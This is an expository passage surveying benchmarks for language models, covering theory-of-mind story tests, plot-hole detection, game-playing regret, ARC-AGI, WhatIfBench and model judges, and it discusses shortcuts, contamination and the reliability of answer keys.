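The definition doesn't say which of two conflicting statements is the mistake. If we remove "Homer is a janitor", the rest of the story makes it false, and the same goes for "Homer is a financial adviser". Ahuja and colleagues settle this by putting the errors in themselves, so they know which statement came first. Their program works in five steps:

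1. A language model divides a short story into three acts.
2. It lists facts from the first act and keeps those that matter moderately to the plot.
3. It rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model checks whether the changed lines really contradict the first act, and the program keeps the story only if at least four out of five checks find an error.

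Suppose the first act of the original story describes a deaf shepherd. In the rewritten story he can hear, and a wolf's howl wakes him in the second act. After the fourth step, the story describes the shepherd as deaf in the first act and has a wolf's howl wake him in the second.

At least three people then judged each proposed error. They accepted about 70% of some 300 stories, leaving 207. With 207 unedited stories added, the set has 414 stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, averaging 731 words.

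The easier task requires a model only to detect whether a story contains an error. The harder one also requires it to identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. Always answering "no error" scores 50% on both tasks, because half of the stories count as free of errors.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B all did poorly. Giving o1 and o3-mini more time to reason didn't help and sometimes made their results worse. On a further 200 stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, nearly every model was close to chance at detecting whether a story contained an error. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show what current ones can do. Ahuja and colleagues also gave 50 of the shorter stories to nine undergraduates studying English for comparison, and warn that the task is hard for people too because it requires remembering a lot.

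Their scoring assumes that the original stories have no errors. But published stories contain mistakes, such as the changing location of Watson's war wound, and a model that finds a real one in an original loses a point. If 20 of the 207 originals had genuine errors, a perfect reader would be marked right on 394 of the 414 stories, or 95%. This can't explain scores near chance, but it would matter a great deal for a nearly perfect model. Having people check the originals as carefully as the edited stories would reduce the problem.

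Errors are harder to define in folk tales. Many tales have gaps that their audiences never minded, such as a character who forgets a magic object that would have saved everyone trouble. Ahuja and colleagues restrict their test to contradictions, so such gaps shouldn't count, but a model that reports one in an original story still gets the easier question wrong.

A model might also notice a change of style in the edited stories and answer "error" without finding the contradiction. Their later acts contain lines by GPT-4-turbo, while the originals were written entirely by people, most of them long dead. The harder task gives some protection, since the model must also find the earlier sentence. Using some of the completely rewritten stories from the third step as error-free examples would give more protection, because they contain the same kind of writing but should be consistent.

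Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on stories written by models. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the models' summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in their modern retellings. Some of these are probably false alarms, but they would explain the difference only if the detector raises them more often on machine-written text than on old fairy tales, which is possible.

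### Stories that the model already knows

Ahuja and colleagues describe their benchmark as robust to contamination because the edited stories are new. But the original stories come from Project Gutenberg, which models have very likely trained on. A model that has memorized the tale of the deaf shepherd could find the error by comparing the edited version with the original, in which nothing wakes him. A person who had never read the tale would have to find the contradiction within the text.

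A memorised classic can spoil a test even after researchers have changed the story. Newly written mysteries avoid this problem for a while. Zou and Xu tested the models on their first story the day they released it, but on their second more than a week after its release. Board games and radio scripts may stay out of training data for longer if nobody puts them online.

*The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CharToM, a benchmark of 1,035 questions about what characters in classic novels believe, feel, want or intend. Each question concerns a particular passage, but the answer may depend on what has happened to the character earlier in the book. People use the same kind of knowledge when they guess why an old friend has gone quiet at dinner. Short stories invented for a test can't show whether a model uses such knowledge, because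 their characters have no past.

The same group of educated readers did far better on novels they had read than on novels they hadn't, which confirms that the passages alone are not enough. Models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than readers who knew the books, although the novels were almost certainly in the models' training data. Training on the text evidently didn't give them a usable memory of a character's life.

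A high score would be harder to interpret than these low ones. Critics have written about the characters of classic novels for generations, so a model could answer a question about Anna Karenina's motives by repeating published criticism. Testing the same model on a new novel, with the whole book in the prompt, would show whether it can infer characters' motives from the text.

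## Whether success on stories carries over to other tasks

Suppose a model reads the letter story and answers correctly that Ines thinks the letter is in the coat. It takes four steps to get from this answer to the conclusion that the model reasons well about people, and each step needs its own evidence:

1. The model can answer this item. That needs a sound answer key, and the same answer when someone repeats the question or reorders the options.
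2. It can answer other items of the same kind. That needs a random sample of new stories from the same source.
3. It can answer questions about other kinds of story. That needs stories with different settings, wording and rules, which no single shortcut can solve.
4. It can use the same ability to act outside stories. That needs a task in which the model must do something, and in which success depends on what someone else knows or believes.

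Larger samples help only with the second step, and the later steps need different experiments. If a model gets 95 of 100 randomly generated stories right, its true accuracy on that generator's stories is probably between 89% and 98%. Testing ten thousand stories would narrow that range, but the result would still apply only to that generator's stories.

### From what Mary knows to what she does

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can infer what a character knows, predict what the character will do, and judge whether that behaviour was reasonable. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language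 models drafted 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 in which three human checkers accepted every part. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
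| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer what people know but often fail to apply that inference. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning did not address how the neighbour would know about the snake.

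The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because the character is unaware in every story. The right answer to the first question is therefore always "no", and a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on this question while the 3B version scored 62.1%, which is hard to explain unless a tendency to answer "no" raised the smaller model's score. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would fix this problem.

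The last column has a different problem, because "reasonable" is ambiguous. Llama-3.1-405B did far worse than guessing, so it must have been applying some standard consistently, probably whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. Questions about what Mary will do don't have this ambiguity, but GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about Mary's awareness raised its score from 67.0% to 96.9% on what she will do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether it was reasonable. With the same reminder, Llama's score on the last question rose only to 25.8%. Claude could evidently use the fact once it was in the prompt, but often didn't take it into account without the reminder.

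### The dog in the bushes

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and more natural stories. The title refers to research suggesting that apes can't track what other apes know and believe, but the study didn't test chimpanzees. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who stops deep in the brush beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls the dog. The question is whether Mark will next look for Rufus or call 911.

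Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so he will look for Rufus. On 500 questions like this, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, Gemini 3 Pro 67%, GPT-5.4 61% and GPT-4o 49%. Guessing would score 50%. Two people who tried 50 of the questions scored 92%. GPT-5.4 had scored 90% on short, rule-generated stories about where things are, where guessing would also score 50%, so its success on those stories carried over poorly.

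When Yang and colleagues told models to pay attention to what each character knows, accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. Many models probably already understood how people's actions depend on their knowledge but didn't apply that understanding to this question, since an instruction that short can't have taught it to them. Yang and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that models lack this understanding.

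The way the test was made supports this reading. GPT-5 drafted the questions. For each one, it picked something a character couldn't know, then wrote one action for a character who knows it and another for one who doesn't. Human annotators then corrected about 40% of the items. GPT-5 scored only 58% on the finished questions.

Models may also be treating "what will Mark do next?" as a request to continue the story. When a writer puts a dying stranger in the bushes, someone usually finds him, so calling 911 is a reasonable guess at what happens next. The two human readers evidently didn't interpret the question that way. Asking "what will Mark do next, given what he has seen?" would distinguish between the two interpretations.

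A second task used 1,000 longer stories, half of them edited so that a character acts on something he or she can't know. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged whether a story had this fault 68% of the time, compared with 76% for people. GPT-4o accepted nearly every story, including 90% of the faulty ones, while Gemini 3 Pro rejected 72% of the sound ones.

### Predicting a player without beating him

A model that predicts what a character will do is still answering questions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this *literal* theory of mind. They argue that most benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only this and not *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to someone else's.

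They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward a player loses by not playing as well as possible against a particular partner. If $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is what the best strategy would have earned, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

One of their games is rock, paper, scissors. The table shows the model's payoff.

| | Partner plays rock | Partner plays paper | Partner plays scissors |
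|---|---|---|---|
| Model plays rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Model plays paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Model plays scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the partner plays rock 100 times in a row, always playing paper earns 1 per round. Choosing evenly among the three moves earns an average of $(0 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0$, a regret of 1 per round. Mixing evenly is the standard game-theoretic solution because no opponent can exploit it, but it does poorly against someone who always plays rock.

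Llama-2 70B predicted such a partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.971 per round, hardly better than mixing evenly. Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% of moves and had a regret of 0.542. We can work out what Mixtral would have lost by playing the best reply to its own predictions. A correct prediction costs nothing. A wrong one leads to a tie or a loss, with a regret of 1 or 2, so 1.5 on average if both are equally common. Wrong predictions made up 3.3% of the total, which gives

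$$0.033 \times 1.5 \approx 0.05$$

per round, the same as the figure that Riemer and colleagues report. Mixtral therefore lost about eleven times as much as it would have by acting on what it had predicted.

Even when the researchers told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.238, so better predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. A simple program that learned from a table of past results had a regret of 0.083 without that information. Riemer and colleagues suspect that models have trouble reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds, which would be a weakness in handling long prompts more than in understanding other players. The simple program's result also shows that a player can achieve low regret in this game without any concept of a mind.

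Regret is harder to interpret in their version of the prisoner's dilemma than in rock, paper, scissors, where winning doesn't require betraying a partner. Two players who cooperate get 8 points each, but one who betrays a cooperating partner gets 10. A model that always cooperates with a partner who always cooperates therefore has a regret of 2 per round, although it may have understood the partner perfectly and preferred not to betray him.

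A model can also play well while predicting its partner's moves poorly. In rock, paper, scissors against partners that never changed their move, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a regret of only 0.074 but predicted just 63.7% of those moves. Its regret rose to 0.906 against a partner that reacted to its play. All these models were open and released by early 2025, so the results don't show how current models would play.

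### Choosing the same word

In July 2026, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested coordination with a game based on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order, and they win if they pick the same word. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose among *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. What they know about each other varies:

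| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It suits both professions. |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should adapt. |
| Neither | bicycle | It is the only word unconnected to either profession. |

Both players always know who knows what. Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models, using ten scenarios and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models matched on the expected word in about 20% to 30% of games, compared with 1 in 16 for two players choosing at random. Usually, the mistake was that the informed player ignored the other's ignorance. When neither player knew, most models matched on the expected word in 10% to 30% of games when prompted to think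 about the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt.

The game needs no answer key, because any match wins. But Rocca and colleagues count only matches on the expected word as successes and call the others accidental, so their scoring still relies on an authored answer key. The key for the last condition is open to dispute. A tailor who sees *scalpel* and *stitches* on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose *stitches*, and a surgeon who sees *fabric* could guess that the other player is a tailor and make the same choice. Nobody has tested what pairs of people would choose.

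Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning. It may have had an advantage in finding the expected word, because the words in each scenario were the ones it predicted a tailor or a surgeon would think of. Testing the models on scenarios by another author would show how much of its lead remains.

### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns ExploreToM's belief questions into tasks. The model gets a list of goals, and it can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it can't tell anyone anything. For example, the goals might be that Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is in reception, and Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model should then bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to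 reception.

The same method would work for the letter. To make Ines wrongly believe that it is in the coat, the model would put it there in front of her, send her out and move it to the vase.

Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. For each task the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals come true and asked the model about every belief and location involved. A model passed this version only if all its answers were right. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model that answers the questions correctly can also bring about the beliefs. The next table, calculated from the counts that Slater and colleagues report, covers the 440 false-belief tasks.

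| Model | Answered the questions | Achieved the goals | Achieved them, if it answered correctly | Achieved them, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

Gemini answered the questions better than GPT-5, but it was the worst of the four models at carrying out the tasks, and GPT-5 was the best. Each model was more likely to succeed at a task when it had answered that task's questions correctly, but for GPT-5 the difference was small. It achieved the goals in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had answered wrongly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may have made them better at problems presented as tasks. A model that acts step by step also has more chances to reason than one that answers a question.

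People achieved 55% of the false-belief goals. All 40 participants had passed two practice tasks, and only one person attempted each task. GPT-5 scored higher, but the participants used a drag-and-drop picture of the rooms, while the models worked in text.

A task that requires action can still have a shortcut. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, achieved about 88% of the goals that involved only true beliefs, but only one of the 440 that involved a false belief. A model can often give characters true beliefs by keeping everybody in the room while things move, without working out who has missed what. These tasks are also very different from dealing with real people, since the characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see.

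### Does training on stories transfer?

If story tests measure a general ability, training a model to do well on one kind should improve its score on others. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, which has the model write out its reasoning and an answer, then strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They trained one copy on each combination of three benchmarks (Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM), using 900 examples per benchmark. They held out OpenToM, a separate benchmark of longer stories, as well as FANToM's questions that ask for a list of people and Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions.

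Training on FANToM raised accuracy on its yes-or-no questions from 27% to 91.5%, but the trained models did little or no better on other questions. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. On FANToM's list questions, the best trained model scored 45.9%, against 43% before training, even though these questions are about the same kind of conversation.

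A model trained on Hi-ToM's first three orders scored 94.2% on the fourth-order questions, up from 34.2%. But it scored only 73.3% on first-order questions, which should be much easier. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had learned statistical patterns in the dataset.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a likely pattern, which is to answer a question about what A thinks B thinks C thinks with the place where the object was when A left. The answer doesn't depend on B or C, but it is right for 95% of Hi-ToM's questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. In the letter story, this rule correctly gives the coat as the place where Ines thinks Tom thinks the letter is, but it fails for what Tom thinks Ines thinks, because Tom never left.

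They checked eight benchmarks by asking a language model to propose such rules and by looking for telltale wording. Hi-ToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM failed the check, so all of Sarangi and Salam's training material came from benchmarks with shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on four that passed, including OpenToM. Its score on OpenToM rose from 46% to 83% with ordinary training on correct answers, and to 89% with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. They report that the second method also improved results on datasets left out of training and on higher orders of belief.

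The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sarangi and Salam kept OpenToM out of training entirely, while Zhong and colleagues' 89% is for a model trained on other OpenToM questions. A model could score high in the second case without improving in the first. Both papers found that training on ExploreToM made Qwen slightly worse on Hi-ToM, with its score falling from 43.6% to about 35% in Zhong and colleagues' study.

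That result conflicts with Sclar and colleagues' finding that the same kind of training nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score on Hi-ToM. Sclar and colleagues started from a different model and used far more examples than Sarangi and Salam, and either difference could affect the result. Training both models on the same examples would be a simple way to find out.

The positive result depends on the four chosen benchmarks being free of shortcuts, which is hard to prove. Zhong and colleagues estimate that asking a language model to look for shortcuts finds about 80% of the simple ones. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 51% to 100% on one type of OpenToM question. The model may have learned to track beliefs, or it may have found a shortcut that the check missed. All the models in these experiments are small, so the results don't show what such training would do for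 a frontier model.

### What a bad score or a good one can mean

Several of these failures could come from the wording or the length of the test. Models did much better on the story about Mark when told to consider what he knew, and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on StorySim partly because it ran out of space to reason. The way a test is presented can also lower people's scores. Slater and colleagues first gave their human participants the tasks as text, and when the participants did badly, the researchers built the drag-and-drop version rather than conclude that the participants lacked theory of mind.

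Blaming every failure on wording while accepting every success would be inconsistent, since a rule like the one for Hi-ToM can also produce a high score. Both failures blamed on wording and suspected shortcuts need to be checked by changing one thing at a time, as Ullman did.

Some researchers want to drop the weaker tests. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, report that the psychologist Geoff Bird called for this at a workshop in January 2026. Defenders can reply that a test of one component is useful even if it predicts nothing else. An eye test can explain why a driver keeps missing signs, even though it doesn't show that someone can drive. Slater and colleagues defend simple tasks on these grounds. A failure in a realistic task could have many causes, so they prefer to start with a few well-controlled demands and add others one at a time. PDDL-MIND is similarly useful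 because it separates errors in following events from errors in reasoning about them.

Riemer and colleagues accept that predicting behaviour is enough when a person wants only an insight from the model and will make the decision themselves. A novelist who asks whether a character could have known about a letter needs only a correct answer, so it doesn't matter how well the model plays rock, paper, scissors.

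The eye-test comparison works only if the larger task needs the ability being tested, as driving needs sight. GPT-5's results cast some doubt on this for belief questions, since it usually brought about the right beliefs even after answering questions about them wrongly. One wrong answer failed a whole set, so some of those failures may have been slips. Asking each set several times would show which errors persist, and whether GPT-5 can still bring about the beliefs it consistently gets wrong.

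## How story tests compare with other benchmarks

In a story test, an answer such as "Ines thinks the letter is in the coat" is correct because somebody wrote five sentences that make it so. Other benchmarks use proof checkers, running code, experts, puzzle designers or another model to determine which answers are correct. Each method can produce different errors, so a score of 80% doesn't mean the same thing on every benchmark.

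### Proofs and programs

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. It can check a proof without anyone knowing beforehand whether the theorem is true, whereas a story test's author has to decide the answer, or the rules that produce it, before asking the question.

Turning a long human proof into a form a computer can check is hard work. Gonthier and colleagues spent about six years doing this for the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups (*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, 2013). Checking every step can expose gaps that human readers have missed.

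Models also prove theorems that nobody had proved before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in the mathematics of networks. Nobody could have written an answer key for such a problem in advance, but a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid.

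People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. We could write the rules of the letter story in a proof checker's language and have a model prove that Ines believes "coat". The checker would confirm that this follows from the rules, but it couldn't confirm that people keep believing what they last saw, because the proof assumes that rule.

Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the test lists are [1, 4, 9] and [2, 3]. A program that returns the last number passes both tests but would fail on [5, 2]. This is the same kind of shortcut as naming the last place the letter went. Software tests show exactly whether a program's results are correct, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to include.

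### Checkable tasks and hard-to-score ones

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

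Models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but they have further to go. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

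*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, offers a reason for such differences. It found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. Reinforcement learning needs a signal that an answer is right, so developers can train models more easily on these tasks than on tasks that need human judgement to score.

Anyone who can generate a million stories with computed answers for testing can also generate a million for training, as Sclar and colleagues did on a smaller scale. A high score on generated belief stories may therefore overstate how well a model understands stories whose answers no program can check.

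### Questions written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions with definite answers, written by specialists in many fields. The answer key depends on what the specialists know, so if a chemist gives the wrong product of a reaction, the key is wrong. The letter story's author, however, can't be wrong about which container Tom used last.

When the exam came out in January 2025, every model its makers tested scored below 10%, so mistakes in the answer key hardly mattered. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools. If 5% of the listed answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95%, and researchers would need to find those mistakes before they could tell the best models apart. Since the exam's release, its makers have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions.

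New questions are expensive because they need a specialist, and they stop being new once they are online. Invented stories are much cheaper to replace, but they test very little specialist knowledge.

### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid, getting every cell right. The designer fixes the answer by choosing the rule, as an author does in a story test. But the puzzles use no language and require almost no knowledge of the world, so nobody has to judge how a character would act around someone else.

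These puzzles were hard until recently. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system, the best in the December 2026 competition results, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. According to *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026), Chen's system worked offline on a hidden test set, so it couldn't look anything up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. In that system, several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, then another agent revised their answers.

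ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of the games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%, according to Faisal.

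GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% on the same hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference lies in what the model could remember. In the standard set-up, it kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, and software condensed records that grew too long. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where the model scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other. OpenAI had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

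Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize now publishes both. The standard set-up compares models under identical conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. An exact answer key doesn't determine which set-up a benchmark should use. Story tests have the same problem. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ran out of space while listing StorySim's events.

ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A near-perfect score is good evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems where nobody has fixed the rules.

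### What-if questions with no single answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for such problems. One example question is what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. A good answer could describe the slower spread of mobile internet, or the devices people would have carried instead. That world has no written rules and cannot be rerun like a text game.

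To build the benchmark WhatIfBench, Wang and colleagues collected 611 questions from websites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and xkcd's *What If*. They rejected those with no clear premise or too little context, among others, and kept 220. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

GPT-5.4 scores each answer as follows:

1. It divides the answer into separate claims and draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each claim to any claim that the answer presents as its result.
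2. It looks at one arrow at a time and says yes or no to whether the answer explicitly supports that link. The *process score* is the percentage of arrows that get a yes.
3. It marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each item in a list of requirements written for that question. The average, converted to a percentage, is the *rubric score*.

The final score is the mean of the two.

Wang and colleagues say that the process score measures coherence and whether an answer's text supports its own causal links, not whether those links are true. The answer "If the moon vanished, the tides would weaken, and the weaker tides would make the sea boil" can score 100% because it states both of its links outright, although weak tides don't boil the sea. The answer "The moon vanishes. The tides weaken." relies on a real causal link but doesn't state it, and GPT-5.4 is instructed to reject links that a reader must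 supply from outside knowledge.

The rubric score partly accounts for truth, since an answer with a major factual error can average at most 6 out of 10. Such an answer could still get a final score of $(100 + 60)/2 = 80\%$, which is higher than any model's average. GPT-5.4 would probably give it a lower score, but the formula doesn't require this.

One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. A model answered that they would have had little effect on the war but a large effect on the debate about women in the military. It scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five requirements, for a total of 25 out of 50. It got the 3 because it didn't explain how the country would have come to allow women in combat. That history could affect what followed, so the requirement is reasonable. But the question presents the pilots as given, and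 the prompt's only instruction was to answer "carefully and directly". Neither indicated that a fifth of the rubric marks depended on the years before the war.

The table shows the average scores and the same models' accuracy on two benchmarks with fixed answers. IfQA consists of factual questions with a counterfactual premise, and CounterBench contains questions about formally specified causes.

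| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | IfQA | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 92.57 | 83.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 91.86 | 79.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 90.00 | 78.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 90.43 | 85.71 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 93.00 | 76.74 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 89.71 | 80.00 |

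WhatIfBench separates these models far better than IfQA, where the best and worst are only 3.3 points apart. Its ranking also closely matches a general index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.09 for IfQA and 0.37 for CounterBench). Wang and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks capture different abilities. They may be right, but WhatIfBench could also match the index because it measures general ability more than counterfactual reasoning, and six models are too few to tell.

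Wang and colleagues also describe the benchmark as "far from saturated". Newer models might score higher, but it is unclear how much higher anyone could score, because they report no results for answers written by human experts. The process scores in particular seem low for reasons other than bad reasoning. Three people who checked a sample of the graphs accepted over 93% of the causal relations, while GPT-5.4 accepted only 54% to 66% of the links in the main test. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4 is instructed to say no by default. Another is that when an answer presents one group of claims as the cause of a second group, the program can draw an arrow from every claim in the first to every claim in the second. Three causes and four effects would give 12 arrows, but few writers would state all 12 links.

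The process score also varies with how a model writes. When the researchers prompted GPT-5.5 to use a step-by-step causal method, its overall process score hardly changed, but it fell from 72.8% to 64.0% on science questions and rose from 57.4% to 68.3% on history and society.

### When a model replaces the answer key

A score depends more on a model judge's own judgment when the judge is given a less specific standard. In the *Watson & Holmes* mysteries, GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a known solution. A checklist leaves more for the judge to decide, and a rating of overall quality leaves nearly everything.

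Some of a judge's mistakes do little harm. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are really correct. Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. The expected score is

$$ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)p.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 78%. With a harsher judge ($a = 0.80$, $b = 0.02$), they score 72.2% and 64.4%. Both scores fall by about 14 points, but the order stays the same. This may be why replacing GPT-5 with Llama as OmniToM's judge raised scores by at least 14 points but barely changed the ranking. On WhatIfBench, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 changed final scores by at most 1.57 points and left the ranking unchanged.

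A judge's errors matter more if they favor one model over another. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both. If it also accepts 20% of the wrong answers from the model that writes more confidently, but only 5% from the other, they score 72.5% and 68% despite being equally accurate. A second judge that also favors confident writing would appear to confirm the difference.

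Comparing a model's grades with people's is therefore more informative than comparing them with another model's. On WhatIfBench, GPT-5.4's final scores correlated at 0.83 with people's scores, which correlated at 0.94 with one another. Its average error was small, but it is less reliable than a second person would be. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason for caution because an answer to an open what-if question is an argument.

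### A story that completes a sequence of pictures

The letter story leaves open what Tom would have done if Mara had stayed. By contrast, *Narrative Augmented Reasoning Challenges*, the website of the NARC project at the University of Idaho, uses a story to settle what a sequence of pictures leaves open.

Each puzzle is a sequence of three to eight coloured grids with at least one hidden. In one, colour fills a grid column by column from left to right, and the solver must draw a hidden grid that comes after the full one. In the accompanying story, a painter covers a wall from left to right, one strip a day. Rain then washes off the first day's work, so the hidden grid has an empty column on the left. A similar puzzle is about a quarry where the newest cut crumbles, so the empty column is on the right. The pattern of filling fits either answer, and only the story determines which is correct.

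The researchers gave 12 models the grids alone, the story alone, and both together. A puzzle has the "NARC property" for a model if the model solves it only with both. They then repeated the successful cases with two changes, known as ablations:

- They shuffled the grids, to test whether their order mattered.
- They replaced the story with an alphabetical list of its key terms, to test whether the words were enough.

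All 11 models that tried the painter puzzle solved it only with both the grids and the story. Nine of them never solved it with the key terms, as we'd expect if they needed to know what happened to which strip. When the text described the missing column literally, seven of the 11 could draw the grid from the text alone. In another puzzle, a pumpkin's carved smile turns into a frown overnight. The key terms were enough for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B to solve it every time, presumably because "frown" reveals the answer.

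As of November 10, 2026, Kimi K3 had the NARC property on 170 of the 326 active puzzles, the most of any model. These counts don't rank the models, because a puzzle that a model can solve without the story doesn't count for that model.

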